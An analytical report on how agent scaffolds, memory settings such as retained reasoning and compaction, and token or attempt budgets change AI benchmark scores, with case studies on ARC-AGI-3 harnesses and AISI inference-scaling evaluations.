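Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to examine cost and accuracy for 18 models on several agentic benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks had one general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers drew a separate curve for each scaffold, showing the best accuracy any model achieved at each price. The two prices may therefore belong to different models, and a user who kept the same model and changed only the scaffold might not save as much.

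Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in scores. They used a statistical model to predict accuracy from the benchmark and the price, then added either the scaffold or the language model as a predictor. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more. However, stronger models usually cost more, so the price already accounts for some of the difference between models, which favours the scaffold in this comparison. They acknowledge that the specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis under their guidance.

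*How good is your harness?* (2026) reports a similar result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where choosing the best scaffold gained about as much as choosing the best model. Dan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute only 0.3% of the variation in their results to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. The task accounts for 32%, and the remaining 65% is mostly variation from run to run. These findings are compatible, because the share that any factor explains depends on how much it varies in the experiment. Dan and colleagues compared three strong models in three capable scaffolds. Including a much weaker model or a poor scaffold would have raised that factor's share.

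Neither share measures whether a scaffold helps all models equally. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, Gundlach and colleagues found that a scaffold with a self-debugging step made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching to a specialised research scaffold improved some models and made others worse. This second pattern, an interaction between model and scaffold, is the more serious problem for anyone comparing models. A scaffold that adds 10 points to one model's score and takes 5 from another's can reverse their ranking, whereas adding 10 points to every score would not change it. Model rankings changed substantially across scaffolds on most of the benchmarks, though they stayed largely the same on SciCode, another scientific benchmark.

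### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Epoch AI writes that scaffolds have the largest effect on weaker models. A plausible reason is that a strong model may plan, test its work and recover from errors without a scaffold that makes it do so. The ranges in the survey fit this view, since scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied only from 73.2% to 77.6%, much less than those for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

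Differences in percentage points can mislead, because a model near 100% cannot gain many more. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into log-odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so 80% gives odds of 4 and 96% gives odds of 24. The table applies this to figures from the survey and from Dan and colleagues. The last column divides the odds with the best scaffold by the odds with the worst.

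| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 1.3 |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.8 |

By this measure, the newer Claude models still depend less on the scaffold than the older models did. Kimi K3's 1.7-point difference looks less trivial, because the better scaffold cut its failure rate from 4.0% to 2.3%. But the comparison is rough, because the survey's rows cover different scaffolds and a model tested in more scaffolds will tend to show a wider range.

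Starace tested the idea directly and rejected it. Without the failed attempts, the gap at Level 1 shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace offers two explanations that the data can't separate. On hard questions, a strong model may have more ability for a poor scaffold to waste. Or the strong models may have been so close to their maximum score at Level 1 that differences couldn't show.

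A third possible explanation is that the scaffolds had different tools. For Sonnet and Opus, the large gaps at Level 2 all come from comparisons with ReAct. The two scaffolds with the same tools differed by 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the order Starace had predicted. A strong model may be able to make up for the lack of a planner, but not for a missing tool or a browser that works badly on a particular site. This would also explain why GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did almost equally well in scaffolds with very different tools for editing files, since a model that can type commands can do the same work in any of them. Gemini is a counterexample, because it gained 11 points from a different arrangement of the same tools.

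A scaffold is most likely to change accuracy when it gives the model access to something the task requires or supplies a step the model tends to omit. If several scaffolds all provide what the task requires and the model can organise its own work, the choice between them mainly affects cost. Whether the model can organise its own work depends partly on the task, so a model that no longer needs a scaffold for short repairs may still need one for longer work.

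Training could also make the scaffold more important. Gundlach and colleagues observe that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. They suggest that a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and adapt the scaffold to the model, though they can't confirm from their data that Anthropic gained from this. A model trained this way might do worse in a standard scaffold, so an evaluator who used the same scaffold for every model could underestimate it. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but they have too little data over time to measure a trend.

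## One benchmark, two harnesses: ARC-AGI-3

Most comparisons of scaffolds change the tools, the prompts and the organisation of the work all at once. A September 2026 comparison on ARC-AGI-3 changed less. The organisation behind the benchmark ran one model on the same games in two scaffolds, with no extra tools in either. The scaffolds differed mainly in what the model could remember from one move to the next. The model's best score was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other.

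### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence in AI systems. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that the foundation's studio made for the benchmark. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to learn from, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

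The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a typical person who completed the level. If that person needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels have more weight: in a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first two levels and gets stuck on the third scores 3/15, or 20%. Official runs end when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since finishing at that point would earn only 4%. The final score is the average over all the games.

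This scoring rule penalises forgetting heavily. A model that has lost what it learned on level 2 must use more actions to explore again on level 3, and it is less likely to reach the levels with the most weight.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one of the private sets, which it calls semi-private because the games pass through the providers' servers. The paper describes the public games as easier, and early results support this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.5% on the semi-private one, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). However, ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public set as harder. Whichever is harder, scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

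### What the model remembers between moves

In one of the games, an orange shape mirrors the movements of a blue one. Suppose a model works this out in several paragraphs of private reasoning and then replies with its next action.

If the scaffold discards the private reasoning, the next input contains only the frames, the past moves and the model's visible replies. If the reply was just "ACTION3", the model has to rediscover the rule that orange mirrors blue. If the reply also included a note of the rule, the model can read it on its next turn. The system prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* included a statement that the model's entire reply would carry over, but no instruction to take notes.

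The official scaffold used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the record of that level's start before finishing it. An early note would remain only if the model kept copying it into later replies.

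Two other settings reduce these losses. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so it is available on later turns. Context compaction keeps at least a summary of the oldest moves, while truncation drops them. Neither setting adds information about the game.

### OpenAI's experiment

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set, although it had finished the much longer video game Pokémon FireRed in another scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in these attempts the model thought for a long time before each move and made little progress, because it had to interpret the game afresh every turn.

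OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, which it also uses in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name). The score rose from 13.3% with the official scaffold to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. For example, a hypothetical model that uses 5,000 tokens to work out the game before each of 100 moves writes 500,000 tokens. If it uses 5,000 on the first move and 800 on each later one because it remembers its earlier reasoning, it writes about 84,000.

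OpenAI reports no separate score for either setting, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It says that retained reasoning reduced thinking before each move and made strategies more coherent, and that compaction then raised the score further. It also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, which should matter little because the grids take about one token per character in its models. More seriously, OpenAI gives no error bars or repeated runs, and it had an obvious interest in a higher score.

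### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize, which had no such interest, made a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and found a larger effect. It tested OpenAI's next flagship model on the semi-private set with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used retained reasoning and compaction, the memory features OpenAI had designed for the model.

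| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

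Every run with the Provider Adapter cost less than the cheapest run with the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter runs took about a quarter as long and used about half as many tokens.

Reasoning effort changed the score by 45 percentage points in the Standard harness and only 3 in the Provider Adapter. A model that retains its earlier conclusions may not need to reason much before each move. The Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from keeping the earlier conversation, or a summary of it.

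The same idea might explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. A model without private reasoning may reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. But ARC Prize didn't test this explanation, and its policy is to run each configuration only once, so the difference may be partly luck.

### Did the Standard harness change?

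Sol's 7.8% in July and Astra's 62.7% in September are directly comparable only if the Standard harness stayed the same. Neither ARC Prize's testing policy nor its post about Astra mentions a change between those months.

On 1 June, ARC Prize reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had been replying with only an action, which left no notes for later turns. It rewrote the system prompt to state explicitly that the model could carry context forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Sol's test came a month later, so Sol should have had the new prompt, as Astra did.

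The budget is less certain. The testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, and neither document gives the cost of Sol's run. If ARC Prize enforced the limit for Sol and waived it for Astra, Astra had an advantage that isn't apparent from the harness's name.

### How the scores got mixed up

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points are the gap between the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 are the gap between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses.

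This mistake is still easy to make. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, gives 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without naming the harness for either.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison doesn't establish which model is better, because Sol played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games in ARC Prize's official test. In the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on one set of games and 7.8% on the other.

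### The case for a common interface

ARC Prize wants to measure general intelligence, which it understands as the ability to handle problems the system wasn't specifically prepared for. It excludes help designed for these games because such help reflects the designer's intelligence. It also argues that such help doesn't generalise. A team at Duke University built a scaffold for three public games, and ARC Prize tested it on other games. With the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Since the scaffold helped on one unfamiliar game, this example isn't enough to support ARC Prize's conclusion that gains on known games don't transfer.

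ARC Prize then argues that every model should have the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models. It also says that this interface provides everything needed to solve the games and should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence.

A rule against help designed for the games still allows retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI developed for general use. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts this. The Decoder reports that he rules out scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general-purpose settings of a provider's API, the interface through which programs call a model, if all its users can choose them.

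A common interface also doesn't suit every model equally well. Under the first system prompt, some models had a working memory, but GPT and Gemini had almost none because they didn't write out their reasoning in their replies. OpenAI's models are also trained to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation, so discarding it probably harms them more than it would harm a model that writes its reasoning in the reply. Similarly, using the same prompt format for every model could still favour one of them.

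A low score in the Standard harness is weak evidence that a model can't learn an unfamiliar game, because the model's notes are its only memory between moves. People who played the games had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot every thought after each move would find the games much harder, and their failures wouldn't show that they were bad at exploring or planning. Whether a general system should cope with the interface is a separate matter, and it seems reasonable to expect one to take good notes when it has no other memory.

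The Standard harness still measures a real skill, and Astra was much better at it than Sol. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a compact notation for recording positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note listed, in order, which mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten.

### The case for the provider's settings

OpenAI starts from the fact that a score always reflects the settings as well as the model. Its models learn to keep their private reasoning in the conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long, and ChatGPT and Codex run them this way. OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should rely on tests with these settings, because they best match real use of its products.

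The jump in Astra's scores fits OpenAI's account of how it trains its models, though outsiders can't check that account. The conclusion holds for people who use the model through OpenAI's own products or with the same API settings, but not for those whose scaffold discards the reasoning. OpenAI writes that low scores from generic scaffolds that did this have surprised it before, so some evaluators evidently use them.

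It is debatable whether the memory system is part of the model. There is a strong case for including retained reasoning, because the model wrote the retained text. Compaction is more like a service, since the provider's software decides when to replace the old text. Harding and Sharadin would count both as background conditions, like the rest of the scaffold. By their account, Astra's success with the Provider Adapter is still evidence of the model's capability, because neither feature supplies a solution.

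This assumes that no other program in the provider's system contributes to the answers. ARC Prize can't read the retained reasoning, so it has to trust the provider on this. But the Standard harness requires some trust too. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model could be using its own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize can't see them. The paper predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will end up there. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. As more of these functions move behind the API, a minimal interface will exclude fewer of them.

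Provider-specific settings also make models harder to compare. If each model uses its own provider's memory system, a difference between two scores may come from those systems rather than the weights. That matters to a researcher comparing models, though perhaps not to someone choosing between products. The Decoder quotes Chollet as calling this "a potential parity issue" that is acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now intends to publish results from both harnesses.

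### A scaffold that stays the same across environments

Both of ARC Prize's harnesses withhold tools by default. A scaffold with tools can still be general if nobody adapts it to a particular benchmark. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, built such a scaffold around Codex and used it unchanged on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, a set of grid labyrinths called AGI Maze, and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent could write and run programs and keep files. Each environment came with its own description of the controls and goal, but the ARC-AGI-3 description contained no game-specific rules.

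Rodionov compared two versions that differed in one instruction. The basic version instructed the agent to continue until it had completed the task, and the other instructed it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. No human read the reports, and a short program answered them with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on. Two further versions were specific to ARC-AGI-3. One added a program that restarted the level after the agent lost, and the other specified how the agent should organise its observations and describe the game. The table gives average scores on ARC-AGI-3.

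| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Stop and report | With automatic restarts | Fully game-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Sol scored about 90% in Rodionov's scaffold, which wasn't built for these games, compared with 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's two settings. Besides providing tools, Rodionov gave the agent images of the grid and allowed up to 1,500 actions per level. The result still complicates ARC Prize's contrast between a bare model and a hand-made scaffold, because much of what Sol lacked in the official scaffold was general-purpose.

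The new instruction raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points. Rodionov developed it on those games, so AGI Maze and Terminal-Bench are better tests of whether it generalizes. It raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, by up to 5.2 points, while on Terminal-Bench some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly.

Automatic restarts helped in every case, even though the agent already had instructions to restart after losing, so it didn't always use those instructions well. The fully game-specific version scored higher still. Its lead over the basic version shrank from 26 points with the weakest configuration to 8 with the strongest, partly because scores can't exceed 100%. If the scores are treated as success rates, which is only roughly right, the odds ratio between the two versions rose from about 3 to 5.

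On ARC-AGI-3, each successive version scored higher and cost more on average, and the fully game-specific version cost between 1.7 and 6.8 times as much as the basic one. Rodionov didn't match the budgets, so the better versions may have scored higher partly because they did more reasoning. The games are also public, so the models may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the games' names and discarded every batch in which the agent tried to search the web.

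### A vendor's claim of 99.95%

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own agent toolkit, which it describes as a minimal scaffold that developers already use. It contrasts this with the model's official score of 30.16%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as verified at high reasoning effort.

The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The post mentions 25 games, which matches the public set, whereas verified scores come from the 55 semi-private ones. The scaffolds also differ. In the toolkit, Opus 5 could search a log of the game and write and run programs, and it wrote 734 scripts.

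The post doesn't include the system prompt or the main prompt, so readers can't tell whether they contained advice about the games. The code it does include isn't entirely general. It borrows from PRO-LONG, a scaffold whose developers had helped ARC Prize test the benchmark, and it includes a reminder of the format of ARC-AGI-3 actions. Under Chollet's distinction, that reminder would disqualify the harness from the official test. If the vendor's account is accurate, the result is good evidence that Opus 5 can complete the public games with this help, but ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress. To show how little they can mean, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying human solutions.

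## Budget: tokens, attempts and feedback

Rodionov didn't give the scaffolds equal inference budgets, and the budget can change a score even if the rest of the setup stays the same. A run may also use up its budget before the model answers, which is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer.

### Runs that stop before the answer

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three attempts by the open model Qwen3-8B to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

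A pass rate counts the last two attempts as failures, but only the answer of 353 is known to be wrong. Statisticians call the unfinished attempt a censored observation. The evaluator knows that it needed more than 4,096 tokens, but not how many more, or whether its answer would have been right. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) similarly treats the number of steps an agent needed as censored if the budget ends before an outside check confirms success.

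Scoring only the finished runs can overstate how often a model succeeds within the limit. Suppose 40 of 100 runs finish within the limit and 36 of those are correct. Accuracy among the finished runs is 90%, but only 36% of all runs succeeded. Jiang and colleagues point out that the group of finished runs also changes with the limit, so accuracy figures at different budgets describe different sets of runs.

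### The cumulative success curve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, plots success against the number of tokens used. Each run counts as 0 until the token count at which it succeeds and as 1 from then on. The curve is the mean over all the runs:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the token count at which run $i$ first succeeds, and a run that never succeeds stays at 0. The table shows five invented runs for each of two models, with a limit of 10 million tokens.

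| Run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds at 0.2 million | Succeeds at 0.6 million |
| 2 | Succeeds at 0.5 million | Succeeds at 2 million |
| 3 | Succeeds at 0.8 million | Succeeds at 5 million |
| 4 | Gives up at 1.2 million | Succeeds at 9 million |
| 5 | Gives up at 1.5 million | Still working at 10 million |

Model A's score reaches 60% at 0.8 million tokens and stays there. Model B's score is 0 up to 0.6 million tokens, then rises to 20%, and reaches 40% at 2 million, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 9 million. A therefore leads by 60% to 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, the two are level at 5 million, and B leads by 80% to 60% at 10 million. An evaluator who tested only at 1 million tokens would rank the models in the opposite order from one who tested only at 10 million.

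A larger limit could raise B's score to 100%, because its one failed run was cut off by the limit, but it wouldn't help A, which stopped with most of its budget left.

The curve has two limitations. Its values for small budgets come from long runs. This assumes that the agent would have done the same things under a smaller limit, but an agent told it had only 1 million tokens might have submitted earlier. The curve also can't fall, since a run that has succeeded once stays at 1 even if the model later replaces its right answer with a wrong one. *LLM Complexity* (2026) avoids this second limitation by cutting one long piece of reasoning at each budget and asking the model to answer from what it has written so far. With this method, the answer can be right at 4,000 tokens and wrong at 8,000.

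### What larger budgets added

AISI's largest study of the subject, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same reason-and-act scaffold. It also included earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens. The scaffold compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a second language model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent. Each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct and five without.

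The table compares the top of the usual range of published budgets with the study's budget. The gains are averages over the six models, with the uncertainties McFadyen and colleagues report. The last column converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
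| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are very uncertain. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 public problems, so each problem is worth 8 points, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

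The gain on Terminal-Bench was small, but the budget in the study was only 1.4 times the usual one. That ratio is low because McFadyen and colleagues took the usual budget from the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours, although the median limit is 15 minutes. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench gives much better evidence of a limit, because its scores hardly moved while the budget grew more than 600-fold. Even there, the extra tokens might have helped if the scaffold had included other tools.

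Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, rather than because it reached the token limit. Terminal-Bench was the exception, with 34% of runs reaching the limit. A higher limit alone would have done little for most of the other failed runs, although a different prompt might have stopped the repetition.

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, but they less consistently saved tokens. They also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and a set of 71 short hacking challenges. On the other three benchmarks, the gain had little relation to a model's release date. The evidence that newer models benefit more from a large budget is therefore good for some kinds of task but not all, and most of the comparisons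 include only six models.

Readers often can't tell what budget was used for a published score. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 didn't report a token limit and 47 didn't report a time limit.

### Longer tasks and the time horizon

A token limit affects long tasks most. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking challenges. It compared the time a skilled person takes on each task to the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also has a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

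Estimates of the time horizon therefore depend on the budget. AISI estimates the length of hacking challenge that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the strongest models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model.

If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large should have made tasks at least 20 times as long achievable. The length of achievable tasks rose only six- or sevenfold, so most of the additional long tasks must have remained too hard to complete, or to complete reliably, for other reasons.

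The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had earlier estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In the July analysis, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A low limit can hide progress because it stops runs on the long tasks that distinguish a new model from its predecessor. However, newer models did worse than earlier ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

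These budgets are large but not very expensive. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success increased by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

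Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why inference costs can rise. Models may be using more compute on the same task, or they may be doing larger tasks that would also have cost more to give to a person. AISI's comparison with human working time supports the second explanation, since the tokens needed per hour of human work stay roughly constant or fall as tasks get longer. However, the comparison uses the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, and ordinary runs may be more wasteful.

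### Spending more and being told more

A model with a larger budget can submit more answers, but it needs feedback to learn whether they are right. McFadyen and colleagues separated the effects of extra attempts and feedback by giving the two groups of runs different replies. In the runs without feedback, the model saw "Your answer has been saved" after every submission. In the runs with feedback, the run ended as soon as the answer was correct, and otherwise the model learned that it was wrong. (On HealthBench, it saw its points.) In both groups, the model was also prompted to refine its answer or try a different approach. The table shows by how many percentage points the success rate rose after the first submission.

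| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback significantly improved the final success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from the larger budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so part of that gain came from feedback.

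Feedback of this kind, often called oracle feedback, comes from an answer key, which most people who ask a model an expert question don't have. Oracle feedback can also turn a test of knowledge into a process of elimination. If a model is told after each guess whether it was right, it can answer a four-option question within four submissions by trying every option, even with no knowledge of the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Some of the problem remains, since a question whose answer is a small whole number also has few plausible guesses. In real programming work, however, similar feedback is often available. If the person who wants the median function repaired has a good set of tests, the agent can run them repeatedly.

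The runs without feedback also got some help from the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. The model didn't have to choose among them. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggests that on some benchmarks a language model can choose well among the submissions, which would recover much of the loss without an answer key.

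### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them on one run or on ten independent runs of 1 million each. If a task takes at least 2 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail. But if a run usually goes wrong early by chance, ten short runs may work better than one long run that builds on a mistake.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the full budget for each benchmark, counting a set of ten short runs as a success if any of them solved the task.

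| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Short runs helped most on the two benchmarks that involve no tools, where an attempt needs few tokens. The comparison favors short runs because, as with any pass@k figure, someone still has to identify the successful run. Their advantage was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the six models, including the newest from each company, did better with one long run.

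*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, but at large budgets no faster than repeated independent attempts would have. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that extending one attempt, sampling many and searching over partial solutions are different procedures, so a single budget figure isn't enough to compare studies. A study that reports a limit of 10 million tokens per task should also report how many runs and submissions the limit covers, and the rule for choosing among them.

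### Tokens, dollars, hours or attempts

To compare two models at the same budget, an evaluator has to decide what to hold equal. Matching total tokens counts old text that the model rereads the same as new text that it writes. In the earlier example of a twenty-step run, the calls took in 105,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 were new. A limit on total tokens therefore favours a model that takes a few long steps, and a limit on output alone favours one that reads a lot and writes little. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses weights that reflect costs better. Text that the provider has stored from an earlier call counts a tenth as much as new input, and output counts double. With those weights, the input to the twenty steps counts as 19,500 tokens if the provider has stored all the old text.

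Giving each system the same dollar budget makes sense for a buyer, but it favours whichever system is cheaper per run. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), Codex and Claude Code produced models of comparable quality at median costs of $0.60 and $4.19, respectively. A $1 limit would have stopped more than half of the Claude Code runs and fewer than half of the Codex runs. Prices also change, so another evaluator might not be able to reproduce the budget a year later.

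Wall-clock time matters when people are waiting for the result. *EdgeBench* (2026) records the best result an agent has reached after each period of elapsed time. But elapsed time depends on the provider's servers as well as the model. Epoch AI found that the delay before the first token grew faster than input length for two GPT-5.6 models, but in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5. A time limit may therefore hurt the GPT models more as the context gets longer, even if they are faster on short inputs. Evaluators can at least report how many runs reached the limit. *Morpheus.AI* (2026) gave agents four hours to build simulations of living tissue and reports that 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the limit, so the limit can have had only a small effect on that model's average.

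A limit on steps is easy to enforce but controls token use poorly. *Proof of Time* (2026) found that when a limit on messages was raised from 15 to 30 or 50, token use often grew by a larger factor than the limit, partly because the agent rereads a longer record at each step. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the usual limits on SWE-Bench Pro, 50 to 250 steps, correspond to 473,000 to 16 million tokens, so five times as many steps can mean more than 30 times as many tokens. A step limit also favours models that do more in each step. Matching the number of attempts has a similar effect, since an attempt that uses many tokens counts the same as one that uses few.

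An evaluator could also fix the score and compare the budget each model needs to reach it. METR calls this a measure of cost-efficiency and notes that it gives a finite figure only if the model can reach the chosen score. In the invented example, reaching 60% takes 0.8 million tokens per run for Model A and 5 million for Model B, but A never reaches 80%. METR also discusses the common practice of reporting the score where the curve levels off, which doesn't work if the curve never does.

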